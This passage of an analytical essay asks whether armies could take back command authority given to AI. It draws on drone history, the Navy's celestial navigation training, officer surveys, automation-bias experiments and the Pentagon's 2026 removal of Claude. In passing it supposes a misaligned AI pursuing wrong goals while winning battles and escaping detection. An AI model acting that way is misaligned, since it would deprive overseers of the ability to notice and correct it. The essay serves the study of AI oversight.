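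The drones kept flying until Saigon fell in 1975. In July 1976, Strategic Air Command handed them to Tactical Air Command, which ran the fighters. By March 1979 the Air Force had canceled all its major drone projects and disbanded the unit that flew them. It also cut its five-year budget for drone research from $500 million to $150 million.

Ehrhard rejects the explanation that pilots were protecting their jobs. In the early 1960s the head of Tactical Air Command said that he "wanted no part of unmanned aircraft", but a decade later the same command was fighting Strategic Air Command for control of them, and it opposed the final cuts. General John Ryan, a bomber pilot, was also unimpressed at first. When his superior ordered him to learn about the drones, he flew to Florida, touched one and flew home. After seeing them at work in Vietnam, he became chief of staff and greatly expanded the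 program.

Ehrhard puts more weight on money. The National Reconnaissance Office, a secret intelligence agency, had paid for most of the wartime drones. When it withdrew in 1974, drones had to compete with piloted aircraft for the Air Force's own budget, and they did badly. Planners wanted a drone unit in Europe that could fly at least 18 radar-jamming sorties a day. The unit would have cost $35.3 million a year to run, while a wing of 72 F-4E fighters cost $25 million and could fly hundreds of sorties a day.

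The mission had also changed, as the Air Force was now preparing for a war against Soviet forces in Europe, where the launch planes and recovery helicopters would have been easy targets and the enemy could have jammed the drones' radio links. The newest model would have counted toward American limits on nuclear cruise missiles under the SALT II arms control treaty, although it had no nuclear role. Satellites, an improved U-2 spy plane and stealth aircraft offered other ways to do the drones' work.

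Ehrhard had served in the Air Force for 26 years and was advising its chief of staff when he published the study, so he had some reason to defend the service. But his figures are detailed, and they make cost and the change of mission the more likely causes. This is a problem for skeptics, because if conservatism didn't end the drone program, the case can't show that conservatism would end AI command. It does still show that an air force can give up a technology that worked well in a war.

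Ehrhard's account of the air-launched cruise missile better supports the case that command authority could be taken back. The Air Force resisted the missile because it competed with the B-1 bomber, and powerful civilians, including Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and President Carter, pushed it through. The episode fits Posen's theory and suggests that officers resist hardest when a machine threatens the job at the center of their service. An AI that commands brigades would threaten that job, unlike a camera drone.

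However, pilots had never stopped flying reconnaissance. Even in 1972, the busiest year for drones, drones flew only 12 percent of reconnaissance sorties, and piloted tactical aircraft flew 3,853 dangerous missions. When the Air Force gave up its drones, it already had crews and aircraft for most of the work. Giving them up still left a gap, because the only low-level tactical reconnaissance aircraft remaining was the RF-4C, which dated from 1964 and never received equipment to transmit its pictures in flight. The Air Force could accept that gap because it wasn't fighting a major war. In the 1990s it went back to drones, sending the Predator to the Balkans, and by 2008 the US military had more than 5,000 drones of all kinds.

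### When the AI becomes the tradition

Military conservatism makes an army slow to hand over command to an AI, but it could later make the army slow to take command back, because it favors whatever is already established. Cavalry officers in 1920 defended the horse because they had built their careers on it, and an officer who learned staff work by supervising an AI would have the same reason to defend the AI.

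Whether conservatism helps the minister therefore depends on when she acts. In the US Army, an officer typically becomes a major after about ten years and a colonel after a little more than twenty. Suppose the minister's army promotes officers at the same pace and has had the AI running its headquarters for five years. Her generals, colonels and majors began their careers under the old methods, and only the lieutenants and some of the captains have served only with the AI. After fifteen years, most of the majors who would have to do the staff work would have joined an army that already used the AI, and after twenty-five, so would most of the colonels.

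A war could shorten these periods, because casualties create vacancies and armies promote young officers quickly to fill them. Rosen's theory gives her another reason to hurry. If the army promoted officers during the war for getting good results with the AI, it has already created a career path for AI command, and those officers will advise her successors.

Procedures can become traditions too. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* predicts that armed forces that adopt AI will further standardize their processes to make automated decisions possible. An army would then have manuals, data rules and offices that exist because of the AI. The people in those offices might defend their work even if they had no strong opinion about who should command.

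Skeptics might reply that human command is a much older tradition than any technology. Armies teach cadets the campaigns of great generals, and a few years of AI command would not change that. But an army can keep the name of a tradition after the practice has changed. American cavalry regiments still exist, but they use armored vehicles and helicopters instead of horses. Similarly, an army attached to human commanders could keep a general in charge of every headquarters, with the title, staff and formal responsibility, while she approved nearly everything the AI proposed. This kind of conservatism would do more to prevent a formal grant of authority to AI than to prevent de facto delegation.

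### How the US Navy lost and recovered celestial navigation

Sailors once found their position at sea by measuring the angles of stars with a sextant. The US Naval Academy taught this skill, celestial navigation, for more than a century. By 1995 the Global Positioning System (GPS) could locate a ship within feet. The academy cut its course in 1998 and the Navy ended all training in the fleet in 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015). *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), a Navy news release, says the academy removed the subject in 2006. The dates may differ because the academy kept a few lessons after dropping the full course.

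Tradition did little to save celestial navigation at the U.S. Naval Academy. Retired sailors protested in 1998 that the academy would no longer produce real mariners, but the superintendent cut the course after consulting ship commanders, and the midshipmen were relieved. The Navy did this without the pressure of war, because GPS was a better tool and the timetable was crowded.

The Navy began to restore celestial navigation training in 2011, five years after ending it in the fleet. It started with navigators and assistant navigators on surface warships, Ocean Navigator reports. The Naval Academy resumed lessons in summer 2015, and the Navy planned to start training enlisted sailors again in fall 2016. By then a cohort of officers had missed the subject. "New lieutenants, they don't have that instruction," an academy instructor said in KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*.

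This is encouraging for the minister in one respect, because the Navy acted before any disaster. It worried that cyberattacks could disable electronic navigation and that ships had no backup, although Arneson considers ordinary equipment failures a more likely danger. The chief of naval operations ordered the subject back into the curriculum, and the Navy added it to its manual of required officer skills so that the change would last.

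The Navy could also get help from outside. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and one of its instructors shared his materials. The Naval Academy still had its old sextants. A retired Navy captain had set up a private foundation to preserve the skill, but it disbanded in 2002. "The old celestial navigators all passed away," he told the Los Angeles Times. An army that gave its headquarters' work to an AI might need an ally, or one of its own staff colleges, to keep teaching the old methods.

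The academy restored only three hours of instruction, though, within a larger navigation course. Midshipmen learn the principles, and some of them practice at sea, but the Navy wanted a backup and kept GPS as its main tool. To return decisions to humans, the minister would need hundreds of officers who could work together quickly against an enemy who, unlike the stars, keeps changing his methods.

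She can't tell from the dates how long that would take. Most of the delay came before the Navy decided to bring the subject back, and once the academy resumed teaching, it expected the class of 2017 to graduate with a basic knowledge of it. Five years is therefore a poor estimate of training time, but better evidence of how long a service can go without a skill before it starts to correct the mistake, even when the correction is cheap and hardly anyone opposes it.

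### Whether armed forces are still slow to adopt AI

Conservatism could also help by keeping armies from relying on AI. An army that adopted AI slowly would still have plenty of officers who could work without it. But Sullivan, a law professor at West Point who writes in a personal capacity, argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than most civilian institutions. A hospital that uses a faulty AI may face lawsuits, so doctors prefer tools they know. An army fears falling behind its enemies more than it fears buying something that fails, because taxpayers cover the loss.

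Sullivan cites the contracts, worth up to $200 million each, that the Pentagon signed with four competing AI companies in 2025. He also cites Israel, which went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day with the help of AI tools. Civilians on the battlefield suffer the harm from mistakes there. Secrecy makes those mistakes hard to find, and Sullivan concedes that outsiders can't determine how accurate the Israeli systems are.

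Sullivan's article is about adoption, but the same conditions would affect revocation. If other people suffer from the AI's errors and few officers hear about those errors, the army has less reason to give the AI up. But an organization that can write off failed projects at public expense can also afford to write off an AI it no longer wants, and he notes that many costly weapons never reach the battlefield.

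His main evidence that the US military wants speed is the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy. In this January 9 memorandum, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, tells its leaders that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't define alignment, which in a bureaucracy often means agreement among offices. If the department meant it in the AI researchers' sense, it judged misaligned AI to be a smaller risk than delay.

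Sullivan says the strategy effectively penalizes units that adopt AI too slowly, but the text only directs budget officials to review exercises and experiments that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems, with a view to adjusting their resources. For revocation, this may matter more than a penalty on units, because exercises are where officers could practice running a headquarters without AI. An exercise in which the system fails and officers take over might survive the review if its organizers presented it as a test of the AI, but one that only kept the old methods in practice would be an obvious candidate for cuts.

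Other provisions push in the same direction. The department will base future funding mainly on measures of how much people use its AI systems and how the systems affect missions. A board that meets monthly can waive requirements that aren't set by law. The strategy also calls for the services to redesign their procedures as if today's AI had existed when they first wrote them. A service that did this thoroughly would have no older procedure to go back to. However, program managers must buy systems whose parts another company can replace without the main contractor's help, which would make it easier to swap models.

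The memorandum can't show that the services obeyed it. Its use of a board to remove barriers is some evidence of conservatism, since the secretary wouldn't need one if nobody were putting up barriers. In Posen's terms, a civilian leader was forcing change on a reluctant military. But Maven had become the US military's primary AI operating system by March, so the claim that armed forces adopt new technology slowly doesn't describe American decision-support software in 2026 well. The claim may still hold for formally granting command to AI, which no state is publicly known to have done.

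If civilians can push AI into a headquarters against military resistance, they can presumably push it out again. The minister would meet less resistance if her officers had not yet come to regard AI command as normal. If Rosen's theory is right, promotions should indicate how far they have come to accept it. The strategy orders every service chief and combatant commander to appoint someone to lead AI integration, but it doesn't mention promoting officers who are good at using AI in combat. If the services start promoting such officers, AI methods will become harder to remove as those officers rise.

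## Whether commanders would want their authority back

A colonel who commands a brigade has usually spent most of her career working toward the post. Her reputation among other officers and her chance of becoming a general depend on how well she commands. Skeptics can therefore argue that officers like her would help the minister, because they would have personal reasons to want their authority back even if the army as an institution had grown used to the AI.

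A commander would also have a legal reason to want her authority back. Courts can punish her for crimes her troops commit if she should have known about them and failed to act. Nobody can put an AI in prison, so if it chose the targets, prosecutors would still look for a responsible human, and she might have to answer for decisions she hadn't really made. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, argue that human command must remain "embedded and actionable at every level", and they accept that this will slow some decisions.

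Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) helps explain why the officers' wishes matter. Feaver borrows a model from economics in which a principal gives work to an agent but can't watch everything the agent does. Civilian leaders are the principal and the armed forces are the agent. Officers can "work", which means doing what civilians want, or "shirk", which means following their own preferences instead. A general who deliberately delays an order he considers foolish is shirking, even if he works hard. Whether officers work or shirk depends on how far their preferences differ from the civilians', how likely civilians are to find out, and how severely civilians would punish them.

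If the officers want their authority back, the minister hardly needs to watch them. If they don't, they can formally obey her order to take it back while the AI goes on making the decisions, and she would have to inspect their work to find out.

### What officers tell researchers about AI

American officers say they want people to stay in control. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers studying there and at the Naval War College, a group from which the United States draws its generals and admirals (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). The officers imagined a large war in which the Army used a new AI-enabled technology, and they rated their trust in nine versions that differed in accuracy, degree of human control, number of civilian deaths and other features. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous and 0.68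 when it shared control with people. One officer wrote, "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision."

The difference is statistically significant but small, and even the fully autonomous AI scored above the middle of the scale. Accuracy mattered about as much, since trust rose from 0.59 for a moderately precise system to 0.70 for the most precise one. An AI that had performed well for years might therefore regain most of the trust it lost by being autonomous. The officers also trusted shared control more than fully manual operation, so they weren't asking to return to command without AI.

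Trust was about the same whether China, Russia or an American ally had also adopted the technology, which weakens the general staff's argument about the neighbor across the ceasefire line. Some officers felt less confident when an adversary had it, and one pointed out that China might have developed countermeasures.

The survey was small. Brookings' *Trust but verify*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports nearly 100 usable responses and warns that the sample doesn't represent the US military. More importantly, officers may endorse systems they don't trust, as Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*. A colonel who expected to lose more soldiers without the AI could say in a survey that she disliked it and still advise the minister to keep it. In 2026, some Pentagon users resisted losing Claude, which had only supported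 their decisions.

Younger people entering the army seem just as reluctant as Lushenko's officers to hand decisions over entirely to machines. He notes that he and the philosopher Robert Sparrow found the same attitude in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024).

Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed the ground controllers who direct air strikes. As Lushenko summarizes their 2019 study, support for crewed aircraft over drones was stronger when troops were under fire. Human pilots flew the drones of that time remotely, so this preference doesn't necessarily show that soldiers want a human in charge when the danger is greatest. The controllers may have wanted somebody overhead who could see the battle and shared some of the risk, and an officer at a distant headquarters would offer them neither.

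### How people give up judgment and keep the title

An officer can want authority and still not use it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for automation bias (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Broadly, people who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, while those who knew more judged it more accurately.

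Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the AI's advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0 percent. Looking only at trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimated that cadets followed its advice 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

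The cadets also rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, about as often as the civilians did. This supports the skeptics, because it suggests that future officers trust their own judgment, sometimes more than they should. But the cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent). Officers would have much more reason to trust an AI that had helped win a war. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

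There are two other reasons for caution. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Also, a cadet can check a wing shape against a guide in seconds, but no guide shows a colonel whether a campaign plan is right.

Time pressure might make officers give in to AI more often. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) applies a University of Pennsylvania study to war. According to Gupta, a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it. The findings in the study itself, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), are more complicated.

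Shaw and Nave had 1,372 people solve seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a version of ChatGPT that they had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others. In the first experiment, people who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time. People with access to the AI solved 31.5 percent of the puzzles it got wrong, compared with 45.8 percent of all puzzles for people without access. Access also raised people's confidence by about 12 percentage points, even though roughly half the AI's answers were wrong.

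People followed wrong answers about as often with the time limit (72.3 percent) as without it (74.6 percent). The tripling comes from combining all three experiments and comparing how often people followed a wrong answer with how often they corrected it. The estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). Under the limit, people corrected wrong answers only 6.2 percent of the time, about 12 percentage points less than without it. They were also more than twice as likely to reject the AI's answer and then give another wrong one.

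If officers behave similarly, those in a rushed headquarters may object to the AI nearly as often as those in a calm one, but their objections will be worse. Officers who saw their corrections fail might then reasonably stop making them.

Shaw and Nave also found a partial remedy. When they paid people 20 cents for each right answer and told them immediately whether they were right, people rejected the AI's wrong answers 42.3 percent of the time instead of 20.0 percent. A commander has far stronger reasons than 20 cents to get a decision right. But in war she rarely finds out quickly whether she did, and she can never find out what would have happened under the other plan.

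The best-known military testimony comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a targeting system called Lavender. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing but a stamp of approval. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said its systems were tools for analysts and that the analysts had to examine each target independently.

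Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the early accounts of checks lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, senior commanders kept the important decision of how sure the system had to be, even if the officers below them exercised little judgment about each target. Neither the testimony nor the denial shows how often officers rejected the targets Lavender proposed, so it remains unclear whether they had delegated the choice of targets to it.

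### Letting the machine take the blame

Legal responsibility gives a commander a reason to take her authority back, but it can also give her a reason to follow the AI. If soldiers die after she overrides an approved system, investigators will have a record that she rejected its recommendation, whereas if she had followed it, she could cite that record in her defense. Kahn and colleagues note that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, and approving a recommendation already on the screen feels more like inaction.

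Suppose a commander disagrees with the AI and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she is right. If she overrides it and is wrong, her career suffers a loss of 10. If she follows it and it is wrong, she loses only 2, because she can share the blame. Her expected loss is 0.4 × 10, or 4, if she overrides it and 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, if she follows it. She will therefore follow the AI even though she believes it is probably wrong. With these invented numbers, overriding it would make sense for her career only if she were more than 83 percent sure she was right. If the army punished both mistakes equally, she would override it whenever she thought she was probably right.

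Lushenko's survey offers slight evidence that officers think about blame. Officers who favored congressional approval for military AI trusted the technology more, though the result was only weakly significant. Lushenko suggests that political approval may help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong.

Blame is hard to assign even when people formally approve every target. Gupta describes an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed 168 people. Maven had suggested and ranked targets in that war, but press reports didn't establish whether it had proposed the school, which may have been on American target lists for years. A preliminary Pentagon review pointed to an intelligence error about the location. Annett and Giordano expect blame in such cases to become harder to assign as authority spreads among the people who design, authorize and operate the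 systems.

The leaders who introduced the AI can't blame it as easily. Lushenko expects that after a war lost on an AI's advice, the people who adopted that advice could face anything from censure to removal. That risk might make leaders careful about adopting an AI. But once they had adopted one, they would have a reason not to look for signs of misalignment, because finding any would mean admitting that they had put the wrong system in command.

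### Why each commander might delegate when all would rather not

Even if all commanders want to keep their authority, they might still give it away. Suppose two brigade commanders in the same army can each delegate to the AI. A commander who delegates gains 3 points because her brigade reacts faster and her record improves. But each delegation also takes 2 points from both commanders in lost standing, because it helps convince ministers and the public that an army doesn't need people like them. The table shows each commander's net result.

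| | Second commander keeps authority | Second commander delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **First commander keeps authority** | 0 for each | First: −2; second: 1 |
| **First commander delegates** | First: 1; second: −2 | −1 for each |

Suppose that each time a commander delegates authority to AI, she gains 3 points and every commander, including her, loses 2. If the second of two commanders keeps her authority, the first gets 1 by delegating and 0 by keeping hers. If the second delegates, the first gets −1 by delegating and −2 by keeping hers. The second commander faces the same choice, so both delegate and end up at −1, although both would have had 0 if neither had delegated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The loss grows with the number of commanders. If all ten commanders in an army delegated, each would end up with 3 − 20, or −17, yet each would still do better by delegating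 than by keeping her authority.

On the same numbers, a commander might not take her authority back after the war. If she alone does so, she goes from −1 to −2, because she loses the AI's help while her colleague's delegation still lowers her standing. She would want to take it back only if the others did too.

Peace alone might solve this problem, however. With no battles to fight, the gain from delegating could fall from 3 to 1. Each commander would then lose more by delegating than she gained, so she would take her authority back whatever her colleague did. In this example, the same is true of any gain below 2. But a colonel who has never run a headquarters without the AI may still gain a great deal from it in peacetime, because she would otherwise have to learn the job in front of her subordinates. A tense ceasefire would also keep the gain high.

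### Whether a single order would solve the problem

Skeptics can reasonably answer the two-commander example by pointing out that a general can order both commanders to make their own decisions, which raises each one's payoff from −1 to 0. The prisoners in the dilemma have no such superior and can't make binding agreements. Armies are unusually good at solving this kind of problem, since they routinely get people to do dangerous things that each would rather leave to someone else.

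The order works well if the AI sends commands directly to units, because the general can see whether it has stopped. It works less well against de facto delegation. Each commander would still gain 1 by quietly approving everything the AI proposed, so the expected punishment has to be greater than 1. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the punishment has to be greater than 10. The same is true in Feaver's model, where an order to an agent works only as well as the principal can check on the agent. The general could improve the odds of catching offenders by slipping false recommendations into exercises and seeing who approved them.

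Somebody also has to want to give the order to take authority back, and a general doesn't necessarily share her colonels' interest in doing so. Other writers have imagined "centaurs", teams in which a human directs machines, but in the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and the ethicist Adam Henschke expect "minotaurs", in which an AI directs humans. A colonel in such a team would take orders from software. The general above the colonel wouldn't, and she might find that the AI carried out her intentions more faithfully than colonels with ideas of their own.

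The minister's interest differs again, because the 2 that commanders lose with each delegation is a loss to their profession, not to the country. If the AI saves soldiers' lives, a responsible minister wouldn't end its authority just to protect her colonels' standing. She would need a reason that mattered to the public, such as the risk that the AI was misaligned, and she couldn't judge the size of that risk from the commanders' unhappiness.

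Senior American leaders say publicly that people will stay in charge. The head of US Central Command, which ran the war with Iran, has promised that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to Gupta. Vice President JD Vance told Air Force Academy graduates that AI changes warfare but not who makes the decisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Vance to USAFA Grads*. These promises would make it embarrassing to give an AI command formally, but leaders could easily keep them while delegating command to it in practice.

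Other statements suggest different priorities. In a 2024 article quoted by Lushenko, Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt wrote that soldiers might drink coffee in their offices while an AI managed robotic war machines. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, said his core concern about Anthropic was that military users might depend too much on a single untrustworthy tool. A second supplier could ease that concern without returning any decisions to officers.

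If the chief of the general staff doesn't want to give the order, the minister can dismiss him, the kind of punishment Feaver's model relies on. But the new chief might well be one of the officers the army promoted for their results with the AI.

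## What the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 showed about replacing software

Skeptics also argue that software is easier to replace than officers because it has no tenure, loyal troops or pension. An army that abolishes a colonel's post has to reassign or retire the colonel, whose friends may object, but it can simply delete a program and install another. A minister who stopped trusting the AI that directs her brigades might expect to replace it in less time than it takes to train a lieutenant.

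The US government came close to testing whether command authority given to AI in wartime could be taken back when it ordered its armed forces to stop using Anthropic's model Claude in 2026. It gave the order one day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

### Dismissing an officer and relieving one of command

American law makes it hard to end an officer's career. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* (2011) allows only three ways to dismiss a commissioned officer. A general court-martial, the highest military trial court, can sentence her to dismissal, another sentence from that court can be commuted to dismissal, or the president can order her dismissal in time of war. PolicyRisk's *§1161 Commissioned Officers* (2026) lists the same grounds as of August 2026. Congress had not declared war on Iran, so it isn't clear that the president could have used the third.

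The services also have a slower way to remove an officer. They can review her record at any time and require her to show why they should keep her, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §1181* (2026). The reasons can include poor performance, misconduct and national security. To remove a reserve officer with at least five years' service without her consent, a service usually needs a board's recommendation or a court-martial sentence, according to OpenJurist's *10 USC 12683*.

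These rules protect an officer's commission but not her command. In April 1951, during the Korean War, President Truman relieved General Douglas MacArthur of all his commands without a trial or a hearing. MacArthur kept his rank. General Matthew Ridgway, who already led the main American ground force in Korea, replaced him.

The minister wants to end the AI's power to give orders, so relief from command is a better comparison than dismissal. Software has less of an advantage here, because a government can already replace a general in a day. Software still has a political advantage, since no AI can address Congress as MacArthur did, although its supplier can lobby and sue. Truman's order replaced MacArthur with Ridgway but left the post itself in place.

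### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

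The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces lawfully use their tools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, worried that Claude might stop working in the middle of a mission, and told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. According to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, the Pentagon's spokesman denied that the Pentagon wanted fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank aligned with President Trump. He argued that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of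 a tool the military depends on.

Anthropic said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

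The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, the company could not change it or shut it down. The government didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence on this point. This arrangement has a drawback for a state worried about a misaligned AI, because if Anthropic had discovered a dangerous fault in Claude, it could have warned the Pentagon but could not have switched the model off.

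### From the order to the end of use

On the afternoon of February 27, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and he gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

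People familiar with the dispute had already told Defense One that the military might need at least three months, and possibly twelve or more, to get a tool as powerful as Claude back on its classified networks. They expected that operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the models, change how they shared data with intelligence agencies, and check that the replacements worked as intended.

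Installing another model was easier than replacing what people had built around Claude. A source close to Palantir, the company behind the Maven platform, called the installation "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* But Maven used prompts and workflows that engineers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Any replacement also had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who worked on the automation bias experiments, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

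In March, Military Times carried a Reuters report that some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" the removal of Claude because they were still using it to build automated workflows. Some had gone back to searching large sets of data by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. One IT contractor said the Pentagon's career technicians hated the order because they had only just persuaded operators to use AI. An official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

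Claude had loyal users, and some of them expected the order not to last. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to another company or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly because they expected a settlement. That was reasonable, since Michael had emailed Amodei on March 4, after the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close". The minister could face the same problem. If her officers thought that her successor would restore the AI, they would have reason to keep it ready and put off learning to work without it.

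Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, gave the longest estimate in the Reuters report. He said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that recertification could take months.

On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the military's classified AI work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". He added that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In March, a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

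On October 5 the Pentagon told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* includes the same statement. This was 220 days after the order and 39 days past the six-month deadline Trump and Hegseth had set. The BBC could not establish why the Pentagon was late.

Several people familiar with the matter gave the BBC a different account from Michael's, saying the department had been using Claude as recently as the previous week for research, intelligence gathering and military operations against Iran. Multiple sources also said Claude was embedded in Maven, though the BBC does not report when Maven stopped using it. Kahn told the BBC that the length of the process was a sign that such models are "not just plug and play".

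Both accounts could be true if the late use was outside Maven, in the tenth of the work that Michael said had not yet moved. If Claude was still running inside Maven in late September, Michael was wrong. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to present the move as almost finished. Most of the BBC's sources were contractors or former officials, and several were anonymous. The Pentagon has published nothing that settles which account is right.

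Seven months is well short of 12 to 18, but this doesn't prove Saunders wrong. He was estimating how long it takes to certify a new system, and the Pentagon may have hurried the approvals or already been preparing some of the rival models. It also announced only that it had stopped using Claude, not that it had replaced every workflow people had built with it.

### What the courts decided about excluding a supplier

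Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each in a different court.

Anthropic won in California on August 27, six months after the order. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing the government and had denied it a fair process beforehand. The law in that case covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

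The ruling limited how the government could punish a supplier, but it did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it two to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the government didn't have to show a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble and had "no quarrel" with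 the California decision.

Before the ruling, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, while the California injunction against the wider bans stayed in place. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds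 Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the petition was still undecided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that had favored the executive.

If the September ruling stands, it could help a government that distrusts an AI but can't prove that its goals are wrong. Officials could act on what a supplier's training makes the model do, without showing that anyone meant harm. They would still need to identify some objectionable behavior, and an AI that pursued the wrong goal while winning battles might not show any.

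Neither lawsuit stopped the removal. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed the financial risk to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The war thus made it easier for the government to remove Claude. Judges who defer to the government in wartime would probably also defer to a government that wanted to keep an AI, so their deference helps the minister only if her government supports her.

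### Removing a valued system during a war

The case gives skeptics better evidence than the nuclear and drone examples do, because the government removed an AI that people valued and were using in combat operations. In February, Hegseth had told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". Congress didn't vote on its removal. One of the two laws Hegseth used required him to consult other officials, justify the exclusion in writing and notify congressional committees, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, but it left the decision to him. Many users disliked the order but obeyed it, though slowly. This is strong evidence that an army's dependence on a particular AI isn't enough to keep that AI in place.

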